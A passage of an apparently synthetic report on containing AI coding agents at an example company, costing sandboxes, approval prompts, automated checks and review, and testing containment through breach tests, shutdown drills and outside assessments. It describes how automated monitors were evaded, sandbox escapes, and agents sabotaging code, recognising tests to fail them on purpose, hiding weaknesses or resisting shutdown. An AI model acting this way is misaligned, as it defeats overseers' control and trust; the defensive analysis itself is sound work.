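| Computing | Redundancy, Diversity, Substantiated Integrity | Rerunning key experiments takes 1,600 GPU-hours a day |
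| Tasks the agent can no longer do | Realignment, Privilege Restriction, Segmentation | A classifier withholds a necessary permission in 4,200 sessions a day |
| Engineering effort | Coordinated Protection, Deception, Dynamic Positioning | Someone has to keep the decoys believable |
| Workarounds by staff | Any control that interrupts people | Engineers switch the prompts off |

Lost tasks are the hardest to count, because nobody logs a job that an engineer never gave to the agent.

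Engineering effort depends partly on what the company already has. Ross and colleagues expect Non-Persistence to be easier where a company already runs virtual machines, because it only has to change when and why it refreshes them. They expect Deception, Unpredictability and Dynamic Positioning to be harder to add. These techniques come from fields such as sport and warfare, where there is an opponent to mislead, and safety engineers have had no reason to use them against natural hazards such as hurricanes. MITRE's *Cyber Resiliency Engineering Aid* (2021) gives provisional information on how mature various approaches are and how easy they are to adopt, which can help an engineer decide what to build first.

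### Why routine approvals catch so little

Suppose each session asks its engineer for permission four times, and each prompt takes 30 seconds:

20,000 sessions × 4 prompts × 30 seconds = 667 hours a day

Each engineer would spend 1.3 hours a day answering 160 prompts.

The 93% approval rate mentioned under Privilege Restriction came from users of Anthropic's Claude Code. By August the rate was 97%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of whether people notice a dangerous request. Partway through coding work in a test environment, 1,053 paid professional testers each saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

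The testers had less to lose than engineers working on their own code, and Anthropic was about to make an automated alternative the default. But even if real engineers did three times as well, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. If one session in 10,000 at the example company contained such a command, engineers who performed like the testers would catch about two a week and spend roughly 2,450 hours answering prompts for each one they caught.

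The automated alternative refused 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably reflect preference, but they show that users read the plans.

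The example company could therefore drop routine prompts and have a second person spend ten minutes on each of the riskiest 1% of sessions, or 200 a day. That would take 33 hours of staff time a day, or four minutes per engineer. If those sessions contained half of the dangerous commands and the reviewers caught half of those, the company would catch nearly twice as many as with prompts, in a twentieth of the time.

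### How a firm boundary allows more freedom

An approval prompt is useful only if the command could do serious damage. If a sandbox blocks the network and protects every file outside the workspace, most commands can't do serious damage, so the agent can run them without asking. At the example company, the 84% reduction in prompts that Anthropic measured would cut the time lost to prompts from 667 hours a day to 107. Anthropic publishes a container configuration for running Claude Code unattended.

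Being able to undo an action has a similar effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automated check skips edits inside the project folder because engineers can review and reverse them through version control. A misaligned agent could sabotage the code it was assigned, but a permission prompt probably wouldn't stop it, since the sabotage would look like any other edit.

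Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. Sandboxing can also make a product less reliable. The first version of Anthropic's Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's control program out of the virtual machine and kept only the code that the agent runs inside it.

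An automated check can handle the commands that still need a decision. In tests on real internal use, Anthropic's check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At 200 tool calls per session, that rate would produce 16,000 false blocks a day at the example company. The agent usually finds another way after a block, so the session continues. If each false block delayed the agent by 15 seconds, the company would lose 67 hours of agent time a day.

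The check missed 17% of the harmful actions in an early test, which included only 52 such actions. Anthropic had tuned it for overeager agents and honest mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later designed attacks to get past it, and Anthropic reports that improvements cut the miss rate on these attacks from 12% to 7%. The check runs on a Claude model, so a company containing Claude should treat it as a less disruptive replacement for prompts and still find an independent reviewer.

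Anthropic says that business users of the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. Engineers who chose the check may already have been more productive, and more changes do not necessarily mean more useful work. The figure still suggests that interruptions slow engineers down by more than the seconds they spend answering them.

### What sandboxes cost to run

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) timed Sandlock, their own process sandbox for Linux, on one workstation. It added about five milliseconds to the start of each command, and Docker, a common container system, took about 44 times as long to start. Redis, a widely used database, ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it, but at about 76% of that speed in Docker. When Sandlock had to inspect network traffic, it added about 35 microseconds to each exchange, which is negligible compared with the time an AI model call takes.

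If the example company ran each of its four million daily commands in a new sandbox, Sandlock would add under six hours of waiting a day and Docker would add about 290 hours. Starting one Docker container per session would add less than two hours a day. The choice of sandbox therefore has little effect on the time spent waiting for startup unless the company starts a new sandbox for every command.

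Sandlock is the fastest option but not the safest, because it relies on the operating system's kernel having no exploitable flaw. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine when hostile users share a computer. They list the startup time of one such machine, Firecracker, as about a tenth of a second, so most of the 20 seconds allowed for each session under Non-Persistence would go to loading the repository and its tools.

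Setting up a sandbox may discourage people more than its slowness does. Prasakis (2026) built SideKernel, a Mac sandbox based on small virtual machines, and tested its features but not its speed. SideKernel and Docker's equivalent each passed 19 of 23 tests of features such as sharing files and keeping installed packages, while three competitors passed 12.

Prasakis also surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Only 26 used a sandbox, another seven had stopped, and 35 had never tried one. Of the 33 who had used one, eight complained of having to set everything up from scratch, eight of networking problems and seven of difficulty sharing files. Only four said the sandbox was slow. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security was not worth the effort. The survey was small and informal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among other users.

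### The limit on human review

Reviewing the agents' code takes more human time than any other control. If half of the sessions produce a change and an engineer spends ten minutes reviewing each change, reviews take 1,667 hours a day, or over three hours per engineer.

Research on human programmers suggests that approval from outside the team is one place to save time. DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, found that approval by an outside board or manager slows delivery. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that such approval reduces the share of changes that fail. It recommends review by a colleague, supported by automated tests, with extra attention for high-risk changes. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* adds that a well-designed approval process reduces burnout.

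DORA studied teams making honest mistakes, so its findings do not show that outside review would fail against sabotage. But DORA also warns that when approval is slow, teams combine more work into each release, which makes failures more likely. This applies to agents too, because an engineer who has to wait a day for approval may submit ten of an agent's changes together, and a reviewer is more likely to miss a hidden flaw among ten changes than in one.

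These studies do not measure how much work a company loses to decoys, random audits or a second model supplier, or to a full set of controls running at once. The example company's figures for these losses are assumptions, and a real company should replace them with timings from a trial.

### When techniques help or hinder each other

A company that adds controls one at a time can also overlook how they interfere with each other. Ross and colleagues compare every pair of techniques and note whether one supports, uses, depends on or conflicts with the other. Analytic Monitoring has the most possible conflicts, with six of the other thirteen techniques. The right-hand column applies some of these conflicts to the example company.

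| Techniques | How they conflict | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation and Analytic Monitoring | Security software cannot see inside the agent's virtual machine | Record activity at the hypervisor, broker and firewall |
| Non-Persistence and Analytic Monitoring | Wiping a machine erases evidence | Copy the logs out while the session runs |
| Deception and Contextual Awareness | Staff may mistake a decoy for a real asset | Use few decoys, and keep them away from working systems |
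| Realignment and Redundancy | Removing unused functions may remove the spares | List the backup model as essential, even if it is idle |

Diversity and Redundancy support each other, because spare components are more useful when one flaw cannot break them all. But Ross and colleagues warn that using both enlarges the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker could get in. If the example company uses a second supplier's model to review code, that supplier's servers receive the code, and the model needs its own credentials and network connection. The company can limit the added risk by sending only the change and its tests, and by blocking the model from running commands.

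Substantiated Integrity supports Non-Persistence, for instance by confirming that the image used to rebuild a machine is clean. Adaptive Response depends on Analytic Monitoring, which in turn depends on Coordinated Protection. These dependencies suggest that the company should make its controls consistent first, then build monitoring, and only then automate its responses.

### Three packages for the example company

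Ross and colleagues advise matching the number and strength of protections to the value of what they protect. The example company can do this by dividing its 20,000 daily sessions into three groups.

| | Routine coding | Training code | Weights or production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 19,400 | 400 | 200 |
| Environment | A new small virtual machine, with packages from a read-only store | The same, with memory turned off | Separate physical machines, with every tool installed beforehand |
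| Permissions | One repository, for one session | The same | Read-only, with each change made through a broker |
| Checks before use | Original tests, another supplier's model, and a three-minute read by an engineer | The same tests and model, and two people who each spend 20 minutes | A second person approves each exact command |
| Checks afterwards | Random audits of 1% of sessions | Random audits of 25% | A person reads every session |

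All three packages also use session identities, a policy engine, outside logs, protected backups and Anthropic's kind of automated check. The daily costs in hours are:

| | Routine coding | Training code | Weights or production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading changes or whole sessions | 485 | 133 | 67 |
| Second-person approval | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Random audits | 65 | 33 | 0 |
| Package requests, memory checks and false alerts | 81 | 2 | 0 |
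| **Total human time** | **631** | **168** | **100** |
| **Agent waiting time** | **655** | **40** | **102** |

The packages take 899 hours of human time a day, or 1.8 hours per engineer. Four prompts per session and a ten-minute review of every change would take 2,333 hours. Agents spend 797 hours waiting, or 5.3% of their working time. These totals don't include building the controls or the 1,600 GPU-hours for rerunning experiments.

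#### Routine coding

Nearly half of the waiting in this package is for the second model's reviews, which take two minutes each. Engineers see no permission prompts, because the agent has nowhere to send data and can damage only one repository.

Hidden flaws are the main remaining harm. If one session in 10,000 plants a flaw and the checks together miss one in five, about 140 flaws a year would enter ordinary code. Most might do little damage, but a flaw in a shared library could reach customer services or a training run. The company should therefore apply the stricter set of controls for training code to any repository that sensitive systems depend on.

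#### Training code

Turning memory off causes two-thirds of the waiting here, because agents have to relearn the repository each time. Each session takes 25 minutes of human time, compared with about two minutes for routine coding.

At the same rate of sabotage, an agent would plant a flaw in the training code every 25 days. If each of the two reviewers missed 5% of flaws, and their misses had a correlation of 0.6, as in "Checking the agent's work before relying on it", one flaw would get past both about every two years. If each missed 30%, which may be more realistic for a subtle change to a training method, one would get past both about every four months. Even one flaw every two years is worrying, because a single flaw could affect every later model.

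#### Weights or production

The agent can investigate a problem and write the command that would fix it, but the broker runs the command only after a second person approves it. No session can read the weights. Training jobs load them with code that agents cannot change.

If finding an approver takes 20 minutes and reading the request takes 10, these agents spend about two-thirds of their normal working time waiting. That would be intolerable for routine coding. But with 200 requests a day among 500 engineers, each person sees one every two or three days, too rarely for approval to become automatic. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

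The remaining harms are rarer but worse. An approver may misunderstand what a command does, or the agent may find a flaw in the broker. A destructive command could also destroy up to an hour of work done since the last backup.

### Workarounds, rivals and the price of an incident

Strict controls can lead people to work without any controls. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which in practice allow almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted the automated check because its engineers were bypassing permission checks entirely to avoid prompts.

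The example company can make workarounds less useful by having its broker give credentials only to registered sessions. This would not stop an engineer from pasting code into a personal AI account, so the approved route also has to be convenient, with the usual tools and logins already set up. Engineers may also label sensitive work as routine to avoid the slower package. This is probably happening if the training repository keeps receiving the same number of changes while fewer sessions use its package.

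A harder objection is that controls could slow a careful company enough for a less careful one to build the most capable models first. Anthropic argues that the downside of not deploying agents grows as they become able to do the work of a person or a team. If the amount of agent work limits the example company's progress, losing 5.3% of it would put the company about 19 days a year behind an otherwise identical rival with no controls.

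Incidents also stop work. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened and tested its research environments. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that a significant number of other research workloads would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard.

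OpenAI paused training partly because of the break-in and partly because it had rated the cybersecurity risk of an unreleased model, Astra, as "Critical", a level at which its own policy required a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

If the example company had to stop all its agents for two weeks, it would lose 210,000 hours of agent work. The three packages cause that much waiting in almost nine months, so preventing one such stoppage a year would offset only about 72% of the agent time lost to waiting. It also wouldn't clearly offset the 899 hours of human time the packages require each day, although more than half of that time is spent reading routine code, which also catches ordinary bugs.

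This calculation includes only the company's own losses. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in caused by another company's agents, and stolen weights could harm people who never used the model. A company that ignores harm to others will spend too little on containment.

If competition forces the example company to save time, it should start with routine coding. Spending one minute less reading each routine change would save 162 hours a day, almost as much time as the whole training-code package takes.

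## Testing whether the containment holds

The example company has chosen three packages of controls but does not yet know whether its systems enforce them. In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations from a supposedly closed test environment. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares this case with those at OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that a company has to verify that a boundary holds while the agent is running.

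### Checking that each rule is in force

The simplest tests break a rule on purpose. A short program can run most of them in an ordinary session, with the permissions an agent would have.

| Rule | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach forbidden destinations | Try an outside address, the weights, another session's machine and an unlisted name lookup | Every attempt fails and appears in the logs |
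| Credentials expire with the session | Use a key one minute after its session ends, and a live key from the wrong machine | Every service refuses both |
| Logs are complete | Perform 200 known actions, then crash the machine | The log contains all 200, in order |
| Backups restore | Restore one repository on an isolated machine | Every hash matches and the code builds |

A failed connection doesn't show that the containment works if the test program is broken, so each run should include a check that the program can reach a permitted address. The program should also try to reach each forbidden destination through every shared service, because OpenAI's agents got past the firewall that way.

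If the logging system lost 1% of actions at random, one session of 200 actions would have an 87% chance of exposing the loss (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and three sessions would have a 99.8% chance. Real losses are less random. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI investigators estimated about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because containers had reset or runs had ended early. The test session therefore ends in a crash, to check for this kind of loss.

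Some research systems run such tests automatically. The system in *Parallax* (2026) probes its own sandbox at startup and will not run if any probe succeeds. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a network in which an agent needs a launch permit before each run. Another program checks every 60 seconds that web traffic still goes through an inspection point, and restores the route if necessary. If the example company checked only at startup, a boundary that broke later could stay open for the rest of a 45-minute session. Checking every minute from the hypervisor would shorten that to a minute without delaying the agent.

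### Assuming that one control has failed

The next tests are assumed-breach tests, in which the tester starts with whatever a control was supposed to withhold and sees what stops them after that.

| Control that fails | What the tester starts with | What should stop the tester next | What the tester can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Control of the physical machine | The outer firewall | Interfere with every other session on that machine |
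| Package store | Permission to change packages | Hash checks before installation | Leave messages for other sessions |
| Monitoring | A session that never triggers an alert | Permissions and network boundaries | Sabotage its assigned code, subject to review and random audits |
| Credential broker | Every key the broker holds | Very little | Change any of the 50 repositories |

The last row shows a design weakness, because one failure exposes everything. The company could run a separate broker for each of its three packages, so that a failure of the routine coding broker would not expose the keys to production.

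These tests can also show that a system has fewer layers than its diagram suggests. In the worm experiments, the firewall alone could block most kinds of internet traffic, but no single layer could block web traffic, because the firewall was designed to allow web connections.

People disagree about who should do the testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling capable models to try to escape from production sandboxes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends testing controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. But it would use AI systems only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. The agencies' caution seems right, given how many of the year's incidents began as tests.

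UK AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container escape scenarios, uses a safer setup. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container still cannot reach real infrastructure. The example company could have models attack a copy of its production sandbox inside a similar virtual machine, and let only people and fixed programs attack the live sandbox. The copy may differ from the original, so the company should run the rule-breaking program on both and investigate any difference in the results.

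With 12 controls, there are 12 single failures to test but 66 pairs. Testing every pair would take 33 working days at half a day each, so the company should start with the pairs most likely to fail together.

### Finding what two controls share

An engineer can find those pairs by listing what each control needs in order to work.

| Control | Where its settings come from | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
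| Inner firewall | The policy repository | The physical machine's operating system |
| Outer firewall | The policy repository | Its own hardware |
| Credential broker | The policy repository | The company's login service |
| Emergency stop | A file on the stop server | The company's login service |

Anything that appears twice is a shared dependency. Here, one bad change to the policy repository, where agents may be able to propose changes, could open both firewalls. If the login service fails, responders cannot use the emergency stop, and the broker may not be able to cancel credentials.

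Suppose each firewall is open by mistake 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are open 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If a bad shared setting also opens both on one day in 500, the total rises to about 0.21%, or 18 hours a year. The company can prevent this by storing the outer firewall's rules separately and having different people approve changes to them, but every legitimate change then takes twice the work.

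After making the list, the engineer should disable each shared item in the copy and see what happens. For example, when the login service fails, a broker might stop issuing keys, which is inconvenient, or accept every request, which is dangerous.

The list should also cover services that nobody thinks of as controls, such as OpenAI's package server. Raftari warns that controls can each look acceptable alone but together open a route out. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI company where parallel agents in "independent sandboxes" share findings and code by design. Testing each sandbox alone would miss anything harmful the agents passed to one another.

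Ross and colleagues suggest tracking the percentage of business processes that engineers have analysed for common dependencies and single points of failure. For the company's four essential functions, the pass mark should be 100%.

### Timed drills

A control that depends on people needs to be timed as well as tested. The measures Ross and colleagues propose include how long it takes to isolate the affected component after the first warning, and how long it has been since the last exercise. The pass marks below are for the example company.

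| Drill | How often | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one session's credentials | Daily, by a program | Every service refuses them within one minute |
| Stop every session of one model | Monthly | Nothing is still running after five minutes |
| Respond to a severe alert | Every three months, without warning | Responders pause the activity within 30 minutes |
| Replace a signing key | Every three months | Every service refuses the old tokens within an hour |
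| Restore the training code | Every three months | The code builds within two hours, with at most an hour of work lost |

At 200 tool calls per session, an agent can make about four more calls in the minute before its credentials stop working. In the five minutes allowed for a full stop, 625 sessions could make almost 14,000 calls. The test result should depend on the slowest session, because stopping 624 out of 625 still leaves one agent running.

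Ordinary sessions do not resist being stopped, so the drill should include a test program that starts sub-agents, schedules a later job and copies its own key before it is stopped. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists several ways to stop an agent immediately: revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing queued work and shutting down its sandbox. The company should practise each one separately, in case an agent has disabled the others.

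A monthly stop that pauses all 625 sessions for ten minutes would lose 104 hours of agent work, or about 0.02% of the month's total. Unannounced drills may also lead responders to assume a real alert is only practice, so they should learn that an alert was a drill only after they have finished responding.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (12 November 2026) also advises organisations to test emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

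The Australian guidance covers tests of hacking ability, especially those that give an agent credentials or network access, or switch off its safeguards. It explicitly excludes production environments, where most of the example company's agents work. Its advice on shutdown and credentials applies equally well there, but the company cannot claim that following the guidance makes its production systems safe.

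### Why a clean result is weak evidence

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts its evidence into an agent's means, motive and opportunity to do harm. A containment test measures opportunity, but only for an agent with the tested model's abilities. If 100 escape attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident that the model's true success rate under those conditions is below about 3%, but a more capable model could succeed every time.

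The agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. UK AISI asked a sandboxed agent to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute and its operator's full name, mapped part of the institute's cloud systems and reconstructed a timeline of its research. Charnock and colleagues also cite a training run of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model expressed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. Recognising a test would allow a misaligned agent to fail it on purpose, though recognition alone doesn't make an agent misaligned.

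*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a company that has its deployed model analyse weaknesses in the model's own sandbox. This is useful because engineers can confirm and fix any weakness the model reports, but they cannot tell what it left out. Similarly, an agent that writes flaws to test a reviewer could withhold the ones that are hardest to find, which would make the reviewer look better than it is.

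A second, independent search gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose people find 12 weaknesses in a sandbox and the agent finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The agent found half of the weaknesses that people found, so it probably found about half of all of them, which suggests a total of 20. The two lists together contain 16, leaving about four undiscovered. If the agent hid another six that people had missed, an honest report would have raised the estimate to 32. The estimate is most misleading when the agent is dishonest, so the company should repeat the search with people and another supplier's model.

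Test results also go out of date. Charnock and colleagues note that AI companies' internal systems change continuously as models gain new tools, permissions and uses. Suppose the example company makes 20 changes a week that could affect containment, and each has a 1% chance of opening a gap. The chance of at least one new gap is 18% after a week and 93% after 13 weeks. If the company tested only every three months, its latest results would usually be for a system that had since changed.

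A review can also find no problems because its records are incomplete. Anthropic's first review missed a break-in because it had omitted some sessions. Raftari argues that a review that finds no problems is weak evidence unless the company can show that its transcripts are complete, its logs are intact, its search would have found the problem, and someone independent has checked the result.

A mathematical proof could avoid some of these limits. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes proving that the software between an agent and the outside world enforces its safety rules for every output the model could produce. Such a proof does not depend on how capable the model is or whether it recognises tests. But it assumes that every action passes through the verified software, so it would not cover an agent that bypassed it. Engineers also have to repeat the proof when the software changes.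 Even when the rules are enforced, a rule that lets the agent edit code does not prevent it from sabotaging that code.

### When to test again

*SoK* advises treating changes to prompts, policies and capabilities like any other change to a production system, with a new risk assessment each time. For the example company, that means repeating any test whose result the change could have invalidated.

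| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, or further training of the current one | Assumed-breach tests and the monitor's detection rate, before the model gets the old one's access |
| A new tool, permission or shared service | Rule-breaking tests and the list of shared dependencies |
| A change to a firewall, machine image or broker | Rule-breaking tests, automatically |
| A newly published flaw in software the company uses | An assumed-breach test of that component, the same day |
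| An incident or near-miss | Every test of the affected route, before work resumes |
| Three months without any of these | Everything |

The three US agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A near-miss gives the company a reason to retest before anyone is harmed. The agencies also advise verifying and strengthening containment before restarting agents after an incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes doing this after the institute's July incident. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It was able to resume most of the work by 1 October.

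If four engineers spend a week on assumed-breach tests every three months, each round takes 160 hours, less than a fifth of the human time spent in one day under the three packages. Testing each new model adds more hours and may delay its use by several days.

### Assessors from outside

A company's own testers may share its assumptions, so the US agencies recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. To examine security controls and permissions, the assessors could:

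- try to break out of sandboxes, and measure how long an escape goes unnoticed;
- find out which networks an agent could reach from a compromised supporting service;
- check how the company decides which agents need a sandbox, and whether staff follow those rules;
- see whether agents can obtain compute, data or credentials beyond what their tasks require.

Companies differ in which agents they isolate, so an assessor could check whether Anthropic's unsandboxed agents have access that calls for stronger containment and whether OpenAI's teams follow their own rule about isolating untrusted code.

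As of September 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment of security controls and permissions. The first two embedded assessments had other purposes. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found previously unknown weaknesses in its coverage and in how reliably it detected harm. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

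These assessments are good evidence that outsiders can find problems a company has missed. The approach may not work as well for sandboxes and permissions, because companies may be reluctant to show anyone the details of their defences. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months and limits on what the company may redact.

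The example company could host two assessors and assign one engineer to help them full-time. The assessors should choose which sessions and controls to test, and be able to start a drill without warning the responders. They should also see the results of every failed drill, including those the company later repeated and passed.
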